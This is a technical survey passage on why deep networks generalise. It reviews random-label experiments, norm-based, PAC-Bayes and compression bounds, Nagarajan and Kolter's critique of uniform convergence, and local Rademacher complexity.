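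| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also reached zero training error when random noise replaced the images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

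Images with random labels are also an i.i.d. sample from a distribution, and on that distribution the generalisation gap of trained networks is about 0.9. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the sample size n has the same value for true and random labels, so it must be at least about 0.9 for both. Similarly, a class that can fit nearly every assignment of random signs to the sample has empirical Rademacher complexity close to 1, its maximum.

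Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the networks in the table. The proof projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide. It then places one neuron's threshold just before each point, so that the k-th neuron is active only from the k-th point onwards. The output weights can then be chosen in order, because each new neuron changes the output at its own point but not at earlier ones.

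### What random labels leave open for norm-limited classes

That construction doesn't limit the size of the weights, and it can need very large ones. If all inputs have length at most 1, their projections lie in an interval of length 2, so 50,000 points have an average spacing of 0.00004. Switching the output from −1 to +1 between two neighbours at that distance requires a slope of 50,000. A limit on the norms would exclude such a network, at least if the loss requires a margin.

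The random-label experiments therefore show that the class of all networks with a given architecture has complexity near 1, and Zhang and colleagues likewise exclude more restricted classes from this conclusion. The experiments don't show that a norm-limited class can fit random labels with the margins that a network reaches on true labels. In the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, so norms give some information about which kind of labels a network was trained on.

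Weight decay at its usual strength does not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With it, the Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%. With real CIFAR-10 labels, removing weight decay changed Inception's test accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

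Zhang and colleagues also doubt that a small norm explains good predictions, citing a linear model as an example. Fitting the MNIST digits exactly with the smallest possible weight vector gives a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raises the norm to 390 but lowers the error to 0.6%. The preprocessing also changes the length of the inputs, which weakens the comparison because the linear bound depends on the product MB.

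*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends the paper's updated 2021 version as a detailed review and adds that no satisfactory explanation of generalisation had appeared by then.

### Computed values

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) evaluated several norm-based bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. After training on CIFAR-10, the network classified every training image and 92.45% of the validation images correctly, so the gap between training and validation error was 0.0755. For each bound they computed a capacity C, defined so that the bound on the gap is of order √(C/n). They left out constants, logarithms and factors of depth, which makes the bounds look tighter than they are.

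The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues gave the smallest capacity C among the earlier norm-based bounds, about 10^15. With n = 50,000 images, √(C/n) is about 140,000, nearly two million times the measured gap. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10^17 images. The network's VC dimension gave a far smaller capacity.

Arora and colleagues then proposed another bound. If a network with q parameters, each restricted to r possible values, reproduces all the trained network's scores on the training set to within γ, then by the bound for finite classes the gap of this smaller network is of order √(q log r / n). To find a small q, they project each weight matrix onto a limited number of random matrices, fixed before training. They report the effective number of parameters for seven layers of VGG-19. It is about 1% to 3% of the actual number in layers 9 to 18, but several times the actual number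 in layers 4 and 6. The seven layers have 4.2 million effective parameters in total for 50,000 examples, so this bound is also vacuous, though many orders of magnitude smaller than the others. It also applied only to the compressed network, a restriction that Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) later removed in *Compression Implies Generalization*.

For the path norm the most informative computation is from 2023. In a deep network, the ℓ1 path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products over all paths. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended it to networks with skip connections, offsets and pooling. They proved a bound of order

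(ρ b P/√n) · √( D log(PK) + log(d · d_out) ),

where the first P is the limit on the path norm, the P inside the logarithm counts the different kinds of pooling in the network, K is the largest number of inputs to a pooling neuron, and d_out is the number of outputs. On ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, the bound was roughly 30 orders of magnitude larger than the measured error. Removing most of the weights by standard sparsification lowered it by up to 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves at least 17.

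The bounds also grow with width while test error falls. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As neurons were added, test error kept falling even after the networks were large enough to fit the training set perfectly, but the earlier norm-based measures rose. Much of the rise came from the random initial weights, whose Frobenius norm grows with width, while the distance the weights travelled during training shrank.

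*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity as still often vacuous for large language models.

### Norms that grow with the sample

A bound could be far too large and still shrink at the right rate as n grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent, with one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Setting γ = 10 keeps the first term of the margin bound at or below 0.01 for every sample size, so only the complexity term varies.

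| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | n |
| Spectral margin bounds | at least n^0.68 |

With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls to about 30% of its earlier value and the bounds become at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds shrink as 1/√n when the limit on the norms is fixed, but these networks needed larger norms to fit more examples with the same margin.

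Measuring distances from a different reference than the starting weights, chosen before seeing the data, would not have stopped them from growing with n. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on two independent samples, and the distance between the two trained networks grew with n in a similar way. By the triangle inequality, any fixed reference is at least half that distance from one of the two.

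The result depends on the training setup. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a larger γ did not remove the growth, and the distance from the starting weights also grew under the squared loss. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. With gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at about 10^5 and fell steadily as the number of images n grew. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started at 10^5 to 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude as n grew. The test error hardly differed between the three settings.

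A network's norm can keep changing after the network has stopped improving. In the first Adam setting, the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and went on rising after the network had fitted every training image. Zhang and Louis suggest that scaling up the outputs can still reduce the cross-entropy loss at that point, and that Adam scales them up more readily than plain gradient descent does.

### Do the norms at least rank networks correctly?

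A vacuous bound could still be useful if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all to a cross-entropy loss of 0.01, with three options each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Every combination of these gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000, on which they evaluated over 40 measures.

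Their basic score is Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. A measure can get a high τ by tracking a single choice, such as depth, so they also computed a score Ψ, which calculates τ only within groups of networks that differ in one choice, then averages over the groups and over the seven choices. A measure that reflected depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have τ = 0.362 but only Ψ = 0.11.

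| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

If no two networks tie, τ = −0.537 means that the spectral bound puts only 23% of pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would give a decent predictor. Its score was negative for each of the seven choices and lowest for depth, at −0.908. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, usually narrows the generalisation gap, but stronger dropout came with larger norms. The best measures were of sharpness, meaning how small a change to the weights raises the training loss.

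These results are hard to reconcile with the AlexNet experiments, in which the product of spectral norms was larger for random labels, but the two comparisons vary different things. Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing in random labels changes the dataset artificially, so a measure may distinguish memorised noise from real learning and still fail to rank ordinary networks trained on ordinary data.

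Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging because it can hide a theory's bad failures under particular changes. From thousands of training runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they built pairs of settings that differ in a single choice, with ten random seeds for each setting. For each pair they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink, and they judged the measure by its worst pair. They discarded pairs whose difference in gap was within the noise, which removed most comparisons of width, leaving 328 out of 4,000.

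Across 1.6 million such comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. On average, the path norm did well and the spectral measures did poorly, as in the earlier study. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger sample. The exceptions included the product of Frobenius norms, which sometimes rose with the sample size, mostly in small networks such as those with depth 2 and width 8. Norm-based measures were better than the others at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

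The path norm does worse in a newer benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026). On data from the training distribution, τ is −0.315 for the Frobenius distance, −0.276 for the product of spectral norms and −0.152 for the path norm. On shifted data, the values are −0.226, −0.216 and −0.147. The product of spectral norms has now had a negative τ in studies seven years apart, whereas the sign for the path norm seems to depend on which networks are compared. That fits Zhang and Louis's finding that the path norm and the spectral distances vary widely among networks with almost the same test error. Parameter counts hardly varied among these networks, but this is weak evidence in their favour because they don't depend on training.

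### Where the excess comes from

Part of the excess comes from the class of networks that the bound covers. The class with path norm at most P can have a Rademacher complexity of order PB/√n, so a sharper proof could remove constants, logarithms and factors of depth, but not 30 orders of magnitude. The bound for ResNet18 is huge because it also covers every other network whose weights are as large, including ones that amplify their inputs far more than the trained network does.

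The bounds also assume that each layer stretches its input as much as it can. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption by adding random noise, 10% as long as the input, to the input of one VGG-19 layer and tracking the error through the layers above. The relative error shrank rapidly from layer to layer. This can happen, for example, if a layer with 1,024 inputs passes ten directions through unchanged and sends the others to zero. Its spectral norm is 1, so in a worst-case analysis an error passes through at full length. A signal in the ten directions does pass through at full length, but random noise keeps only about √(10/1,024), or 10%, of its length. Training appears to align the layers with their inputs in this way. The ratio of a layer's actual output to the largest output that its Frobenius norm allows was much higher in trained networks than in random ones, especially in the upper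 layers.

Multiplying layer norms then compounds the error. If the assumed stretch is five times the actual one in each of 19 layers, the product is too large by a factor of 1.9 × 10^13. The product also doesn't depend on how the layers fit together. Gonon and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large when the path norm is zero. For example, if the first layer sends its signal only to neuron 1 and the second reads only from neuron 2, no path connects input to output and the network outputs zero, however large the norms of the two matrices are.

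The path norm fixes this problem but ignores cancellation between paths, because it adds up absolute values. In a network built from random matrices of width 1,024 with entries ±1/32, each layer has a spectral norm of only about 2, but the sum over paths grows by a factor of 32 per layer, or about 10^27 over 18 layers. Although ResNet18 is a convolutional network with learned weights, the calculation shows how a quantity of this kind can become that large.

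Many modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal and make the network's output independent of the size of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, ordinary training with weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching schedule of weight decay. The weights in the second run can be orders of magnitude larger, and any measure that depends on their raw size grows with them, even though the predictions are the same.

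### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Bounds of a different kind are already below 1 for large networks. A PAC-Bayes bound covers a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which one may choose after training. Its extra term is of order √(KL/n), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from a distribution P fixed in advance. If Q contains a single network f, KL is log(1/P(f)), as in the weighted union bound that limits the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), the same approach limited the error of MobileViT, a compact image network, to 40.9% on ImageNet in 2022, where random guessing would err on 99.9% of images. Bounds for language models, including LLaMA2, followed, using quantisation, which stores each weight in few bits. Wilson notes that some recent bounds for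 models with billions of parameters don't require compressing the weights into a smaller space. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the method to language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, by compressing only the change from the pretrained weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers, and uses a version of the bound whose free parameter can be tuned on the same data without adding a penalty to the bound.

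Zhang and Louis doubt that tightness of this kind explains much. In the compression bounds of 2022, most of the value comes from the training error of the compressed network, which is large and rises with n towards its test error. The KL term stays almost flat as n grows on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. They prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that random weights give a function that fits the training set. On two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the test error and ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty. To compute that probability, they approximate the network by a Gaussian process, which describes networks of infinite width, so the bound does not depend on the optimiser used to train the network.

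## Can any uniform bound explain why trained networks generalise?

Removing from the class all the networks that training never produces can tighten a uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which a uniform bound stays close to 1 even after this removal, although the trained models make almost no errors.

### The tightest uniform bound

Fix the data distribution and the training algorithm. Choose a collection of typical samples of size n with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let F contain only the models that the algorithm returns on those samples. Now find the largest value of

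|L(f) − L_n(f)|

over all f in F and all samples in the collection. The tightest uniform bound is the smallest such value that any choice of the collection can give.

Nobody can compute this bound in practice, because F depends on the unknown distribution. It is useful as a lower limit, since any two-sided bound (one on the absolute value of the gap) that covers the models the algorithm returns must be at least as large.

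The definition allows one to ignore a share δ of the samples, but they must be the same samples for every model. Each model may do badly on its own set of rare samples, and excluding these sets for all models may exclude nearly every sample.

### A linear classifier with many noise coordinates

In the main example of Nagarajan and Kolter, each input has a few signal coordinates and d noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise z is a Gaussian vector, independent of the label, whose coordinates have variance 32/d, so its squared length is close to 32. The signal alone determines the label, but it is much shorter than the noise.

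A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase the margin y w·x, so its trained weight vector is Σ y_i x_i. The signal part of this vector is 2nu and the noise part is Σ y_i z_i.

The signal adds 2nu·2u = 4 to the margin of every example. The weights also contain each training example's own noise vector, which adds about 32 to that example's margin. The noise vectors of the other examples are almost perpendicular to it and contribute a random term with standard deviation 32√(n/d), which is about 1 when n = 10,000 and d = 10 million.

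| Example | From the signal | From its own noise vector | From the other noise vectors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier fits the whole training sample S and misclassifies about 0.004% of fresh examples. Negating every noise vector in S, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, gives a new sample S′. Gaussian noise is symmetric about zero, so S′ has the same distribution as S. But the classifier trained on S misclassifies every example in S′.

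The proof requires a sample S with four properties: S is in the collection of typical samples, S′ is too, the model trained on S has population error at most ε, and that model misclassifies every point in S′. Each property fails with probability at most δ, so if δ < 1/4 some sample has all four. The model trained on that sample is in F, and its error on the typical sample S′ exceeds its population error by at least 1 − ε. The tightest uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε for any choice of collection.

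The theorem requires d to be at least of order n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε). It covers the 0–1 loss and the ramp loss with γ up to 1. For larger γ, Nagarajan and Kolter show that the whole guarantee, including the share of training points with small margins, can't be below 1/2 with probability 1 − δ. Giving each model its own bound, as margin bounds do by using the trained weights, doesn't help either. They prove a similar theorem for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which training changes only the output weights.

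### A network that separates two spheres

The second kind of evidence comes from a network that Nagarajan and Kolter trained in the ordinary way, by stochastic gradient descent. The ReLU network had one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons and learned to separate two classes of points in 1,000 dimensions, one distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. Training continued until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly like 1/√n.

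The paired sample was made by moving each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and flipping its label, so it also has the original distribution. The trained network misclassified every point in it.

The network had extended the label of each training point slightly too far, onto the neighbouring sphere. Each training point is only 0.1 from its paired point, whereas two independent points on these spheres are typically about 1.5 apart. Fresh points are therefore too far from the training points for these local mistakes to affect them much.

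The effect depends on the set-up. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the paired sample perfectly, so the argument gives no lower bound there. The effect also weakens when n is too large relative to the network's width and input dimension.

### The error on the paired sample is in the harmless direction

On the paired sample, the empirical loss is 1 and the population loss is almost 0, so the model is much better than it looks. A generalisation bound is meant to rule out the opposite case, where a model does well on the sample and badly on new data. That requires only a one-sided upper bound on L(f) − L_n(f).

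*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) makes this objection. So does *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020), which shows that the argument can't be adapted to one-sided bounds. Suppose every model in F has population loss at most ε. The empirical loss is never negative, so L(f) − L_n(f) ≤ L(f) ≤ ε for every f in F and every sample. A small one-sided uniform bound therefore exists whenever an algorithm reliably returns models with low population loss.

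That bound explains nothing by itself, because proving it requires already knowing that the models are good. But it means the example can't rule out a one-sided proof. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit but reply that existing techniques control both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which usually have a one-sided form, are at least as large as their two-sided bound.

The symmetrization proof shows that the reply is correct for Rademacher complexity. If we exchange the real and ghost samples in that proof, we find that 2R_n(G) also bounds the expected largest value of L_n(f) − L(f). In the linear example, let F be any class, fixed in advance, that contains the trained model with probability 95%. Since S′ has the same distribution as S, F also contains the model trained on S′ with probability 95%. The model trained on S′ misclassifies every example in S but almost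 no fresh ones. The expected largest value of L_n(f) − L(f) is thus about 0.95 or more, and so is 2R_n(G). A Rademacher bound is nearly vacuous here even for a class of excellent classifiers, because the random signs make it also cover the harmless case where a model's error on the sample exceeds its true error.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that some other methods, such as Mendelson's (2021), can bound the gap between training and test error much more tightly in one direction than in the other. With Rademacher complexity, bounding only one direction improves the bound by just a small constant factor.

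### Weight limits fail in the harmful direction too

The failure is more serious for the class that theorists would normally use here. The trained weight vector has length 6√n and the inputs have length about √32, so the bound for linear models gives a complexity of 34 for any n. Dividing this by a margin of 36 and doubling gives 1.9, which is vacuous.

No one-sided uniform bound can solve this problem. Reversing the signal weights of the trained classifier while keeping its noise weights gives a new classifier of the same length. Its training margins are about −4 + 32 = 28, so it still fits the whole sample, but its margins on fresh examples are about −4, so it misclassifies almost all of them. The class of weight vectors of length 6√n contains such a classifier for almost every sample, so the largest excess of test error over training error in the class is close to 1.

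Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in linear regression. The label is w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², so no model can have a population squared loss below σ². The inputs have a fixed number of signal coordinates and a huge number of junk coordinates with total variance λ, where λ grows more slowly than n. The model is the minimum-norm interpolator, meaning the model with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly, noise included. Its population loss still approaches σ². The junk weights fit the label noise but contribute almost nothing to predictions for new inputs, and the signal weights are the same as those from a regression on the signal coordinates alone with a penalty on large weights.

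Fitting the noise requires a squared norm of about σ²n/λ when λ grows with n. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest two-sided gap among models with at most the norm of this interpolator grows without limit. They conjectured the same for the one-sided gap, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in 2026 for problems with at least one signal coordinate.

If the class is restricted to models that the algorithm typically returns, a two-sided uniform bound is still at least 3σ² in the limit. Each training sample can be paired with a copy whose junk coordinates are negated. On this copy, the model trained on the original sample subtracts the label noise instead of adding it, so each error is twice the noise and the loss is 4σ², while the population loss is σ².

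### Analysing a substitute model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep two-sided bounds but apply them to a different model. For any substitute g for the trained model f,

L(f) − L_n(f) = [ L(f) − L(g) ] + [ L(g) − L_n(g) ] + [ L_n(g) − L_n(f) ].

If g belongs to a class with a small uniform bound, that bound controls the middle bracket, and the other two need separate arguments. Usually g will fit the training data less well than f, but its generalisation gap is easier to bound.

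In the linear example, g can be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few parameters, so its uniform bound is small for large n. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this choice and objected that it wouldn't fully explain why the original classifier works. In the decomposition, the last bracket is zero because both classifiers fit the training sample, and the first is about 0.00004 by direct calculation with Gaussian noise. The uniform bound accounts only for the signal weights, and the separate calculation shows that the noise weights are harmless.

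Negrea and colleagues also give a general way to construct substitutes, by forgetting part of the training data. In a slight adaptation of their example, the inputs are random strings of 101 bits and the label is the more common bit. The learner outputs a classifier that is wrong only on the exact opposites of the training strings. With n = 10,000, this classifier has almost no population error. But any two-sided uniform bound over the learner's possible outputs is close to 1, because flipping every bit and label in the training sample gives an equally likely sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong.

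The substitute redraws the first 30 bits of each training string at random, adjusts the labels to match, and then applies the learner's rule. It has the same expected population loss as the learner, because the redrawn sample has the same distribution as the original. It errs on any particular string with probability at most 10,000/2^30, or about 0.00001, so its loss on any sample differs from its population loss by at most that amount. The example illustrates the method but doesn't require it, because one could also find the learner's small error by counting its possible mistakes.

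For regression, the substitute for the trained model is the smallest-norm fit to the labels with the noise removed. The class of such fits has a two-sided bound that vanishes under conditions on how the variance of the inputs is spread over their directions. The statistician can't compute this fit without the noise-free labels, but can use it in a proof.

### Uniform bounds over models that fit the data exactly

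Zhou and colleagues keep the trained model itself but consider only models that have zero loss on the sample and norm at most α times the smallest that achieves zero loss, so the class depends on the sample. Learning theorists have long used bounds restricted to zero-loss models for problems without label noise, as Leslie Valiant did in 1984. The restriction removes the paired-sample counterexample, because the model trained on S doesn't fit S′ and so isn't in the class for S′.

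In the junk-coordinate problem, the worst population loss in this class can be estimated almost by hand. Any exact fit differs from the smallest-norm fit by a vector v that is perpendicular to all n training inputs. The smallest-norm fit is also perpendicular to v, so by Pythagoras the squared length of v is at most α² − 1 times the smallest squared norm, or (α² − 1)σ²n/λ. The population variance in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs is at most about λ/n. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case extra loss of about (α² − 1)σ², for a total of α²σ². Zhou and colleagues prove that the worst loss in the class converges to this value.

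An exact fit whose norm is 10% above the minimum thus has a population loss of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Neither a low norm nor an exact fit is enough to ensure a small loss, but the two together are.

Constants are critical in this argument. Nathan Srebro and colleagues proved a bound of similar form for general data in 2010, but with a factor of 200,000 log³ n, which is 156 million at n = 10,000. Even a factor of 2 would be too much, because the bound would then allow a loss of 2σ² for a model whose loss is σ².

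Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to linear regression with general Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every interpolator with ‖w‖ ≤ M satisfies

L(w) ≤ (1 + a term that vanishes as n grows) · M² E‖x‖² / n,

provided that M is at least ‖w*‖. Apart from the vanishing term, the right-hand side is the square of the Rademacher bound for linear models, M√(E‖x‖²/n).

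They also prove that, when the inputs vary in enough directions, the smallest norm of an interpolator is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/E‖x‖²). Substituting this for M gives

L(w) ≤ ( σ + ‖w*‖ √(E‖x‖²/n) )²,

up to vanishing terms. For σ = ‖w*‖ = 1, E‖x‖² = 25 and n = 10,000, the smallest norm is about 21 and the bound is 1.10, against a best possible loss of 1. The method recovers, in slightly more general form, the conditions under which Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler had shown in 2020 that the smallest-norm interpolator approaches the loss σ². Koehler and colleagues also obtain new results for interpolators with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

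The vanishing terms can be large at moderate sample sizes. The general theorem contains a constant that the proof shows only to be at most 66, and with that value the theorem requires more than 13,000 examples at δ = 0.05. The proof also relies on Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues see no reason to limit the result to them.

A similar restriction works in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. The trained weight vector points along Σ y_i x_i, so it has the largest average training margin, 36, of any vector of its length. Reversing the signal weights reduces the average to 28, and a classifier with no signal weights can reach at most 34. Any classifier of this length whose average margin is within 1% of the maximum must therefore put positive weight on the signal. For n = 10,000 and d = 10 million, every such classifier has an error of at most about 1.2%. So a uniform bound can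 explain the trained classifier's success if the class consists of models that fit the actual sample unusually well for their norm.

### Bounds that use only the model and the sample size

These results use knowledge about the training loss and the distribution. Bartlett and Long prove that some such knowledge is necessary. They study bounds on the excess loss, L(f) − σ² in the notation above, that depend only on the trained model, n and δ, hold for a broad set of distributions, and do not grow too quickly with the sample size.

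For every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the smallest-norm interpolator has excess loss of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half. This holds whether or not the bound was proved using uniform convergence.

Bartlett and Long's proof compares two situations that lead to the same trained models. In the first, the distribution is concentrated on a finite set of inputs, only a constant factor larger than the sample, so a fresh example has a good chance of repeating a training input. If the model saw that input once, it memorised one noisy label, and its squared error on a new label there is on average twice the noise variance. In the second, the inputs are continuous and fresh examples never repeat a training input, so memorised noise does little harm. The interpolator depends only on the distinct inputs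 and the average label at each, and the proof matches the two distributions so that these data look the same. A bound that is valid in the first situation must therefore be large in both.

Koehler and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their bound, because their bound uses the training loss. The loss does differ between the two situations. In the first, an input can occur twice with different noisy labels, and no model can fit both, so the loss is above zero.

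*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) concludes more broadly that no generalisation measure can be tight for all distributions when the model class is rich enough. Ebtekar and colleagues give a counting argument for learning in general that shows the difficulty. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, and the training sample fixes the labels of some of them. Among all labelling rules that agree with the sample, every possible label is equally common at each unseen input. If the class can fit any labelling, the training loss is zero whichever rule is true, so the sample and the model give no evidence of whether the model is right on unseen inputs. A smaller class fits most labellings badly, so a low training loss is evidence about the rule.

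### From constructed examples to deep networks

Nagarajan and Kolter proved theorems for the linear classifier and for the infinitely wide network with fixed hidden weights. For the ReLU network on two spheres, they measured the errors on the paired sample and then applied the same reasoning. They conjecture that in deep networks generally, stochastic gradient descent finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training points. They suggest that these irregularities barely affect the test error but make two-sided uniform bounds uninformative.

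*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates their result, crediting them with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning because such sets contain models that memorise noise. The theorem covers only the constructed cases, and every model in its class classifies fresh examples almost perfectly, so the class contains no memorisers that generalise badly. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) more carefully reports that they "argued" that uniform convergence is insufficient.

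It is hard to check whether the argument extends from these examples to image classifiers. The argument depends on changing a sample in a way that preserves its distribution exactly but makes the trained model fail. Symmetry makes this possible for Gaussian noise and spheres, but photographs have no obvious symmetry of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform bounds can work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

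The linear example also differs from real networks in its margins. They are 36 on training data and 4 on test data, so any margin bound that sets γ = 36 has to allow for a real gap, since the population ramp loss is 0.89. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for this effect in their MNIST networks. When n was large, the average training and test margins differed by much less than the threshold of 10, and the difference shrank like n^(−0.33). The difference therefore can't explain margin bounds that grow with n.

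The positive results are just as far from covering deep networks. The bounds of Zhou, Koehler and their colleagues apply to linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they rely on the exact constant in front of the norm. The known upper and lower bounds on the complexity of deep networks are much too far apart to determine such a constant. In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks avoid overfitting.

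## Do smaller classes of networks give tighter bounds?

The bounds for deep networks are very large mostly because they also cover networks that training never produces. Researchers have tried to exclude these by keeping only functions with a small loss, limiting how far the weights move from their random starting values, and considering only the networks a particular training algorithm can reach.

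### Local Rademacher complexity

Hoeffding's inequality treats all losses between 0 and 1 alike, but a function with a small average loss also has a small variance. If g takes values in [0, 1], then g² ≤ g, so its variance is at most E g. Bernstein's inequality exploits this. With probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the gap of a function fixed in advance by

√( 2 Var(g) log(1/δ) / n ) + log(1/δ)/(3n).

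For a population loss of 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0025, about a fifth of the 0.0122 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The ordinary Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this advantage, because its supremum includes functions with large losses, whose averages fluctuate most. In *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005), Peter Bartlett, Olivier Bousquet and Shahar Mendelson therefore measure the complexity of only a small part of the class, usually a ball around a function of interest.

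Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on the complexity of the functions g in the loss class with E g ≤ r. Suppose ψ is sub-root, meaning that it is non-negative and non-decreasing and that ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing. Then, unless ψ is zero everywhere, it has exactly one positive fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*.

Now take a model with population loss L ≥ r*. Symmetrization, applied only to functions with loss at most L, bounds the expected largest gap among them by 2ψ(L). The sub-root condition gives ψ(L) ≤ √(L r*). Ignoring the random fluctuation around the expected value,

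L ≤ L_n + 2√(L r*) ≤ L_n + L/2 + 2r*,

and therefore L ≤ 2L_n + 4r*. If L is below r*, this holds anyway. A model that fits the training data perfectly has a population loss of at most about 4r*, even if the complexity of the whole class is far larger.

To cover all values of L at once, the full proof rescales every function to a common level. It also replaces McDiarmid's inequality with Talagrand's, which, like Bernstein's, takes the variance into account. The resulting bound has larger constants and an extra term of order log(1/δ)/n.

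### A linear example

Let the inputs have d coordinates and the labels be exactly w*·x. Take the squared loss and only those w whose errors never exceed 1 in size, and write v = w − w*. The models with population loss at most r are those with E (v·x)² ≤ r. A change of coordinates makes the d coordinates of x uncorrelated, each with mean square 1. The condition becomes ‖v‖ ≤ √r, and the inputs have a mean squared length of d. The linear bound then gives √(rd/n) for the errors v·x, and contraction with ρ = 2 gives

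ψ(r) = 2√(rd/n), with fixed point r* = 4d/n.

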